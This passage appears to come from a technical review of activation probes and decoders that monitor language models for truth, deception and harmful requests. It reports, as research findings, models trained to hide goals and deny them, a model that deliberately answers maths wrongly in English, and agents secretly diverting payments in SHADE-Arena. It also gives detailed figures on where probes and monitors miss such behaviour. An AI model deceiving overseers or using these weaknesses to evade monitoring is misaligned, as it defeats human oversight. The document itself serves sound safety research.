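They expect the problem to outlast CCS, because a simulated character's beliefs are as consistent as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude the character's beliefs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

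The contrast pair is the main part of CCS that remains useful. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, makes predictions similar to those of CCS when applied to the differences within pairs, even though it ignores consistency. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that it is about 97–98% as effective. A builder who has labels can train logistic regression on both activations of each pair, which was the best method in the quirky-model experiments. The planted distractions are also a useful test for any new probe.

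### The quirky models

Mallen and colleagues compared seven linear methods on the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. The 12 datasets cover arithmetic, cities, books, science questions, product reviews and whether one sentence implies another.

To compare datasets of different difficulty, they report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

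$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. In the first results column below, the probe is trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In the second, it is also trained on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest.

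| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The 75% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The best probe therefore still misranks about a fifth of the pairs, and an auditor who reads only the percentage might expect better. Scores also vary widely around the average. On capital cities, the models barely learned Bob's errors, which left a gap of only 0.04 to recover, and the best method scored −103%.

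Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also failed to follow the model's output when moved to Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues take the two results together as strong evidence that these models represent the truth in much the same way whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the information was there, and the transferred probes fell short mostly because they didn't find the right direction.

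The layer mattered a great deal. Early layers carried little signal of any kind. In late layers, some probes trained on Alice's prompts switched to predicting Bob's wrong answers. A natural reading is that the model first works out something close to the truth and only later turns it into the answer that suits the character, so the middle layers hold the truth before the answer takes over. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer $l$ that satisfies

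$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

on validation data like the training data. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88. The rule sacrifices a little accuracy on familiar data to stay away from the output.

CCS and the principal-component method did worse than the others but almost never switched to predicting the model's output. If they worked on familiar questions, they tended to work on Bob's too. Their supposed advantage is that they can train on questions nobody can label, but when Mallen and colleagues added those questions to the training data, the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the principal-component method. CCS was also sensitive to the choice of prompts. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 67% with one prompt template to −1% with a mixture of templates, while logistic regression on contrast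 pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

The same probes can also raise an alarm without saying what the right answer is. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of the probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions and fitted a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to them. They then measured how far each new case $x$ lay from that pattern:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

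This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, although the detector was given no examples of Bob. It did less well on the datasets where the models had barely learned to behave differently for Bob. Those prompts also contained his name, which suggests that the detector wasn't just responding to the name.

These results are the most direct evidence that a simple probe can still recover the true answer when a model switches to a false one. But the setup favors probes, because finetuning taught each model to keep two sets of answers, one of them true. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use a single mechanism that never tracks the truth but happens to agree with it wherever people can check. A probe trained on easy questions could then only learn to read that mechanism's answers.

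### One truth direction or several

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why a program trained to predict text might represent truth at all. In its toy setting, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps the model predict what comes next. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. This would explain a fairly general truth direction, but the direction would then depend on patterns in the training text.

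Marks and Tegmark found good evidence that probes can generalize across topics. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with 97% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared this with a classifier that saw only the wording of the statements, which scored 49%. But a probe trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 7% on LLaMA-2-13B and 55% on the 70B version. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features that correlate with truth, and that larger models represent something more abstract.

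Negation shows how this can happen. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies two directions: a general one, $t_G$, and one that reverses under negation, $t_P$. In simplified form, the activation of a statement is

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell the two directions apart and learns $w = t_G + t_P$. If the directions are perpendicular, the score of a negated statement, measured from the mean, is

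$$w^\top(h - \mu) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$$

When $t_P$ is larger, every negated statement gets the wrong sign. Including negated statements in the training data fixes this, because then only $t_G$ predicts the labels.

Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. So the two-direction picture holds for only part of the computation, and probing a deeper layer largely solves the negation problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also suggests that failures on negation depend more on the target model than on the probe.

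Harder questions cause problems that choosing a different layer does not fix. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts about cities handled negations and pairs of facts but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. These probes read only the last token, so probes that read more tokens might do better.

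Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers in ten datasets and were more sceptical. Their probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, and they concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for seven datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another, and training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem.

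Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps are right. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on truths of definition, experience, logic, fiction and ethics, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The same probes barely beat chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a single probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, including these cases of deference. So a general direction exists, but training on one kind of data doesn't isolate it because the probe also picks up directions specific to that kind.

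This result is compatible with the failure of mixtures. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of falsehood in the test, so its success shows that one direction can work for all of them. A builder might still be unable to find that direction without examples of the kind of falsehood the probe needs to detect. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that it is never guaranteed to cover every kind.

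They can also explain which probes transfer. The ordinary angle between two probes' weights is a poor guide, because activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions. Weighting the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, against 56% for the ordinary angle. Unfortunately, computing it requires a probe already trained on the new data, so it can't replace labels.

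The model may not rely on the general direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of the specific directions made the model slightly favour correct answers, while pushing them along the general one made it slightly worse. A monitor can still use a direction that the model doesn't use, but its builder then has less reason to expect that direction to keep tracking truth in unfamiliar situations.

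### What failed transfer looks like in the scores

Failure to transfer does not always look like guessing:

| AUROC on the new data | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Probes for factual truth, tested on flattery (about 0.55) | The probe's direction has little to do with the new labels |
| Well below 0.5 | A probe trained where the user expected falsehoods, tested on ordinary statements (about 0.28) | The probe has partly learned something that runs against truth in the new data, such as what the user expects |
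| Near 0 | A probe for plain statements, tested on negated ones in early layers | The probe has learned a feature whose link with truth reverses |

A score near 0 means the probe gets the answers backwards, so the activations clearly contain something related to the answer. Reversing the output would fix the score on that dataset but ruin it on the original one, so the remedy is to train on both. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous because the information may lie along another direction, or the model may not have it. Training a new probe on some labelled examples of the new kind can show which is true, as it did with the lists of five cities.

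Sometimes the knowledge really is missing. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. On the 32B model, linear probes scored 71–78% on facts from the training data but only about 51% on events after it ended. (They had kept only those later questions that the models always got wrong, which makes the contrast look sharper.)

A baseline can also change what a score means. The larger model's probe scored 55% on "smaller than", which is close to chance. *How High Is 0.6?* found that a classifier trained on the wording alone scored 0% there, because the same pair of numbers gets the opposite label. The probe had therefore picked up something beyond the wording, though not enough to be useful.

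Pooling different kinds of statements can hide the problem. If a probe ranks plain statements perfectly and negated ones exactly backwards, its AUROC over an equal mixture can be 0.5, the same as if it had learned nothing. A builder should therefore compute the AUROC for each kind separately. Even a probe that ranks statements correctly within each kind may give one kind higher scores overall, so that no single threshold works for all of them.

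## Turning a score into a probability and a flag

A probe outputs a score. Whoever decides what to do about a high score needs to know how often texts with that score turn out to be bad, and how many false alarms the reviewers can investigate.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

A difference-of-means probe has no natural scale, because doubling its weights doubles every score without changing the ranking. Logistic regression outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not be a reliable probability. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment on city statements, each probe had 4,096 weights and about 1,100 training examples. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training set perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, training then keeps enlarging them, because moving each output closer to its correct label always lowers the loss. The probe's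 outputs end up near 0 or 1, even for new statements it misclassifies.

A calibrated probe's probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are positive. To calibrate a probe, the builder needs labelled examples that it did not train on. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, to the raw scores $s$ of those examples:

$$p = \sigma(a s + c)$$

Suppose logistic regression gives some texts a raw score of 4, which it converts to a probability of 0.98. Only 80% of the held-out texts with that score are positive. Platt scaling with $a = 0.35$ and $c = 0$ converts a score of 4 to a probability of 0.80 and a score of 2 to 0.67.

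Isotonic regression sorts the held-out examples by score and finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the score rises. If four equal groups, from lowest score to highest, contain 10%, 40%, 30% and 80% positives, it merges the middle two and gives both 35%. It can fit any rising curve, not just an S-shaped one, but it needs more examples than Platt scaling because with few examples the fitted probabilities follow noise. Neither method makes the probe better at ranking texts. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ leaves the AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can alter it only by creating ties.

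Even a well-calibrated probe goes wrong when bad cases are rarer in deployment than in the calibration data. If the share of bad cases changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else changes, the correct probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A probe calibrated on equal numbers of good and bad texts might give a text a 0.9 probability of being bad, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of deployed texts are bad, the odds become 9 × (0.01/0.99), or about 0.09, and the probability falls to about 0.08.

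This formula can't help if the good texts start to score differently. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on nine open models. The probes were meant to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They set each threshold to flag 5% of honest transcripts like those in the training data, then tested the probes on exam questions where a hint had sometimes changed the model's usual answer. On seven of the models, their most flexible probe flagged between 0% and 7% of the honest answers, close to the target. On the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, that probe and another flagged between 20% and 97% of them.

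The remedy is to recalibrate on deployment data. If nearly all of that data is harmless, the share the probe flags is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate, even without labels. Estimating how many bad cases the probe catches still requires labelled bad cases. Further training can also shift the target model's activations, so a calibration applies only to the model version used to measure it.

### From many token scores to one verdict

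A probe that reads every token produces thousands of scores for a long transcript, and the builder has to reduce them to one. The obvious choices are the mean and the maximum. Suppose that harmless tokens score −1, that a harmful request consists of 20 consecutive tokens scoring 5, and that the probe raises a flag above 0:

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean of 10 consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
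| 100 tokens, including the harmful request | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens, including the same request | −0.99 (missed) | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 6 | −1.00 | 6 (false alarm) | −0.3 |

Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. The maximum avoids this but gives every token a chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token crosses the threshold with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a text of $n$ tokens raises a false alarm with probability

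$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at one in 100,000, this probability is 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and over 99.9% for one of 900,000. The real increase is slower because neighbouring tokens have related scores, but longer texts still give the probe more chances to be wrong.

A third option is to learn which tokens matter. An attention probe passes each activation through a small network to get $y_j$, and computes

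$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j\, v^\top y_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q^\top y_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top y_k}}$$

where $v$ and $q$ are now learned vectors. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, so this is still an average, and long texts can still dilute it. Suppose that each of the 20 harmful tokens gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. They then have 98% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 6% in a text of 900,000.

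Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured these effects in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and chose the thresholds without using any long ones. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed harmful or ordinary requests among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

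| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average of linear scores, then the maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separately learned maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts added to the training data | 1.3% | 1.2% |

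Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed probe for further tests. A single odd token is unlikely to trigger it, and it can still detect a harmful passage surrounded by a million harmless tokens. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini.

The selected probe still missed 26% of the attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 14% and 21%. Changing how a probe combines tokens solves the problem of length, but it doesn't help the probe recognise disguised attacks.

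Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried using two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. This helps only with attacks that score between the thresholds, since a disguised attack that scores below the lower one never reaches the language model.

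### How many flags are right

Suppose a probe scans 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad. It catches 90% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. That gives 90 true flags out of 100 bad transcripts and 99 false flags out of 9,900 good ones, so only 90 of the 189 flags, or 48%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad transcripts, $r$ the share of those that the probe catches (its recall) and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

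$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When bad transcripts are rare, this share depends mostly on $f$. If only one transcript in 1,000 were bad, about 8% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad transcripts. To see the exchange, suppose that the scores of good and bad transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, set far enough apart to match the example:

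| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| Middle | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| High | 0.1% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

The AUROC is 0.995 in every row because it measures the ranking, which is the same in all three. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare bad transcripts are, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many flags will be false.

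Two probes with the same AUROC can also detect very different shares of bad transcripts at the same false-alarm rate. For example, one probe might rank 90% of the bad transcripts above every good one and the remaining 10% below every good one. Another might rank every bad transcript above 90% of the good ones but below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first flags 90% of the bad transcripts and the second flags none. Builders should therefore report recall at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

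Choosing that rate requires a judgement about costs. If missing a bad transcript costs $M$ and wrongly flagging a good one costs $F$, a flag is worth raising when the calibrated probability $p$ exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 2%, and accepting many false flags for each true one is reasonable. Kramár and colleagues weighted errors differently because real attacks are rare and a false flag may affect an ordinary user. When choosing a threshold, they weighted the rate of false flags on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They gave much less weight to false flags on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

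### Deception probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

In an influential early paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regression to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B on simple facts when the model was instructed to be either honest or dishonest. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes this as a move from detecting the lie to detecting the intent to lie. On more realistic tests, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

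The 1% false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary chat, an easy case because the probe gave it much lower scores than honest replies in the deception tests. Apollo Research, which published the work, says the probe may partly detect text *about* deception, so honest replies on suspicious subjects probably raise false alarms more than 1% of the time. The deception in these tests was also generally obvious from the transcript, and the researchers judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

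Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to know how much a larger training set and larger probes would help. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a falsehood, which can usually be identified from something earlier in the transcript. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to conversations from existing datasets. The replies include both "Yes" and "No", and either can be the lie, depending on the earlier answer.

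The researchers tested the probes on agents that use tools. In one scenario from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and hidden instructions tell it to also send $5,000 to someone else. After each action, the researchers append the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the probe once with "No" filled in as the agent's reply and once with "Yes", then subtract one score from the other, which cancels anything that raises both. They label the first step that pursues the secret task and every later step as bad, and all earlier steps as good, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the agent has secret instructions.

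The baselines include language models that read the agent's visible actions but not its reasoning or secret instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught 73% of the bad steps, while Qwen, reading its own transcripts, caught 30%. The figures for Nemotron-3 Ultra were 46% and 22%. The best probe for Kimi K3 caught 64.5%, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which caught 65.1% when requests that OpenAI blocked counted as alarms.

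Results from a second benchmark, BashArena, show that AUROC can reveal little about recall. The table compares Claude Haiku 5.5 with a type of probe that summarises how activations vary together across tokens, using the same steps for both. A refusal by Haiku counts as an alarm.

| Agent | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku | Recall at 1% false alarms, probe | Recall at 1% false alarms, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
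| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

For Qwen, a 0.004 difference in AUROC came with a twofold difference in recall. GPT-6.1 Sol did even worse, because it gave the maximum suspicion score to so many good steps, or was blocked so often, that no threshold could keep its false alarm rate to 1%.

These figures are probably optimistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the good steps of the test itself, which an auditor of a new deployment couldn't do. No type of probe was best for every agent, so someone who had to choose one in advance might get much less than the best result. On SHADE-Arena, the simple linear probes were the best for Nemotron-3 Ultra but caught only 16% of Kimi K3's bad steps. Single steps are also fairly easy to label in these scenarios, and the agents had been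 instructed to misbehave.

The false-alarm rate is also per step. An honest SHADE-Arena episode by Qwen3.5-397B has about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per step would put at least one in about 27% of honest episodes. They probably cluster in some episodes, which would lower that number. An auditor who reviews whole episodes should measure the rate for whole episodes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

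Running a probe takes far less compute than running a language model, but other evidence favors monitors that read text. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection competition, reports that a small judge model worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models. One advantage the judge had over probes was that it could use the context of a whole series of actions.

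The FIBS probes did worse on secrets that training had put into a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven planted-knowledge models from Cooney and colleagues and added one of their own. Each model denied having a goal, and the probe had to separate false denials from true ones. The median AUROC was 0.91, but median recall was only 40% at a 2% false-alarm rate. Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing its probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" did about as well. For the two models that secretly assume the user's gender, this comparison scored 0.96 and 0.97, while the probe scored 0.83 and 0.81.

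The probe did worst on a model that deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but not in Spanish. The AUROC was 0.63, and the probe caught 5% of the false denials. When the conversation first included one of the model's own deliberately wrong answers, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The researchers suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. That may be part of the reason, but a decoder that read every layer scored 0.80 without the reminder, so the activations probably held some information the probe missed. Cooney and colleagues had already found that every activation-based detector they tested did much worse on lies that came from training than on lies that came from a prompt.

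### The record a reviewer needs

Since many flags will be wrong, a reviewer must be able to check each one. The table shows a possible record for a flag in the holiday scenario. The score, threshold and neighbouring examples are invented, but the error rates are those of the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Field | Entry | How the reviewer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Step 32: a transfer of $5,000 labelled "Cabo trip - resort fees" | Checks the recipient's account against the friends whom the user asked the agent to repay |
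| Score and threshold | 5.2; threshold 4.0 | Sees whether the step only just crossed the threshold |
| Known error rates | Catches 73% of bad steps and flags 1% of good ones, on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios | Judges whether those scenarios resemble this case |
| Estimated chance of being right | 42%, if 1% of steps are bad | Decides how much time to spend, and revises the estimate if the 1% is wrong |
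| Nearest training examples | Two false claims about completed payments; one honest report of a refund | Considers whether the probe is responding to dishonesty or to the subject of money |
| Versions | Target model, probe, layers and appended question | Repeats the measurement |

The passage matters most because the reviewer can check it without trusting the probe. The way the probe combines tokens determines how precisely the record can locate the passage. A maximum over short windows identifies a few words, the FIBS method identifies a step, and a mean over the whole transcript doesn't identify a location.

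To find the nearest examples, the builder can compare the flagged activation with the stored training activations, using the covariance-weighted distance that Mallen and colleagues used to detect anomalies. The record should include both honest and deceptive examples, with their distances. If the new activation is farther from all of them than almost every calibration example was, the error rates may not apply to it. The examples can give the reviewer a reason to suspect a shortcut, but they don't prove why the probe raised the flag.

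The error rates also depend on how accurate the labels are. When researchers at Anthropic had GPT-5 recheck candidate examples of deception with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong, which is very low for data of this kind. But even that many errors in a test set could make it hard to tell whether a probe's false-alarm rate is 1% or close to zero. Reviewers should record whether each flag was right, since each verdict is a new labelled example from the deployment itself. They also need to check a random sample of unflagged transcripts, because the flagged ones don't show what the probe misses.

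## Training a decoder that answers questions in words

An auditor who uses probes has to label new examples and train another probe to test each new suspicion. A decoder that takes a written question along with the activations avoids this, because once trained it can answer questions that nobody had thought of during training.

### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

The earliest decoders needed no training. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts an activation from the target model into a second run of the same model on a different prompt. The model then continues the text, in the hope that it can put its own activations into words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) explain in *LatentQA* that this method is often brittle because activations from the middle of a model are distributed differently from the token embeddings that its first layers normally receive.

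Pan and colleagues therefore finetuned the second copy to answer questions about the target model's activations. To make a training example, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" in front of an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave, for example that it would speak like a pirate. The decoder received the activations and one of these questions, and learned to produce the answer. The dataset had 16,732 examples.

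A decoder that always received the activations over the instruction could simply pick out the word "pirate", so for part of the data, Pan and colleagues supplied only the activations over "What color is the sky?" The task is still possible because attention has already carried information about the instruction to the later tokens.

They then told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. Using only the activations over the user's messages, the decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation. It beat SelfIE, an untrained method much like Patchscopes, by 77.3 points. On an easier list that included politicians and fictional characters, its lead over GPT-4 was only 2.7 points. In both tests, the answer was in a prompt the target model had just processed. Finding a secret that finetuning has put into the weights is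 harder, and probably matters more to an auditor.

### How an Activation Oracle works

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder meant to work on models and questions far from its training data. The decoder, called an oracle, is a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Training changes only these added weights.

The auditor runs the target model on some text and saves its activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at one layer for $K$ tokens. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then $K$ placeholder tokens, then the question. With three activations from layer 18, it might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer has run, the code adds one saved activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

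$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction reduces $v_i$ to length one, and the factor in front scales it to the length of $h_i$. If $h_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i = (0, 20)$, the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 200) would give the same result. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and this step puts them on one scale, but it also discards anything the target model encodes in the length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting $h_i$, as Pan and colleagues had done, but at this layer the activations at the placeholders then grew about 100,000-fold during training.

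Training minimises the usual loss for a language model, counted over the tokens $y_t$ of the correct answer to question $q$:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid q, v_1, \dots, v_K, y_{<t})$$

The answers come from three kinds of data:

| Data | Examples | Where the activations come from | What the oracle learns to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions (from LatentQA) | 64,000 | Conversations in which the assistant follows a persona or rule | To "What is the assistant's tone?": "Formal and professional" |
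| Classification | 336,000 | The last few tokens of a text, such as "The city of Paris is in Italy" | To "Is this statement true?": "No" |
| Nearby tokens | 600,000 | A stretch of a web page or chat | The tokens just before or just after the stretch |

The last kind of task, predicting nearby tokens, needs no labels because the text supplies the answer. It also helps with the other tasks. When Karvonen and colleagues devoted 60% of a fixed total of 400,000 examples to it, most scores on Qwen3-8B rose, even though the oracle had fewer labelled questions. They also found that always taking the classification activation from the same position made the oracle brittle, so they varied the position over the last five tokens.

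The million examples contain about 65 million tokens. Training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. A small research group could afford this. The same oracle can read any finetuned version of its target model.

The loss also trains the oracle to make a plausible guess when the activations don't contain the answer, because the oracle then minimizes the loss by giving each possible answer a probability equal to how often it follows that kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report frequent wrong guesses.

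### Results on secret-keeping models

The main test used the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, which hide a word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. Karvonen and colleagues ran each model on prompts that demand the secret, such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The models gave harmless replies. The oracle received a direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", along with the activations over the prompt. It had been trained only on activations from the models before they were finetuned to keep secrets.

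The oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It scored 59% on the secret side constraint, compared with 52%. It identified the user's gender correctly about 97% of the time, also better than earlier methods of this kind.

On one of the three secrets, the oracle did worse than the best method that needs no access to the model's internals, which has the model finish a user's message that begins "The secret is". In another test, the oracle received the difference between a finetuned model's activations and the original's, and it only matched an existing technique. It also did poorly on facts about 100 fictional people that a model had learned through finetuning. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly when given activations over "My name is" and the person's name, while the finetuned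 models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked in the format they had trained on.

The oracle is appealing partly because it needs only one question, while the earlier methods chained up to four steps, tuned by hand for each secret. But it still has settings to tune. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two wordings of each question and kept the one that did better on a validation set. The choice of tokens mattered even more. A decoder trained on the system-prompt questions alone found the Taboo word 4.4% of the time from the whole prompt and 21.6% from the single token that opens the assistant's turn. That difference is as large as the oracle's lead over the earlier method. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't test which tokens work better.

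### Vague answers and invented ones

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on ordinary reasoning instead of planted secrets. They asked questions such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" at 77 points in 33 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical one was that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which would fit almost any arithmetic problem.

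More specific answers were often wrong. While the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. In another experiment, the target model had to solve arithmetic problems without written reasoning, and the oracle had to give the answer just before the target model did. The oracle answered "10" to one wording of the question and usually "12" to another, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's less likely outputs, but Jakkli and colleagues did not check this.

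Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, put much of the blame on the question data. LatentQA's questions are about details of a long prompt that may not survive in the activations the decoder receives, so training on them teaches the decoder to guess. To replace these questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the target model's chain of thought. Sonnet split it in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from that part's activations.

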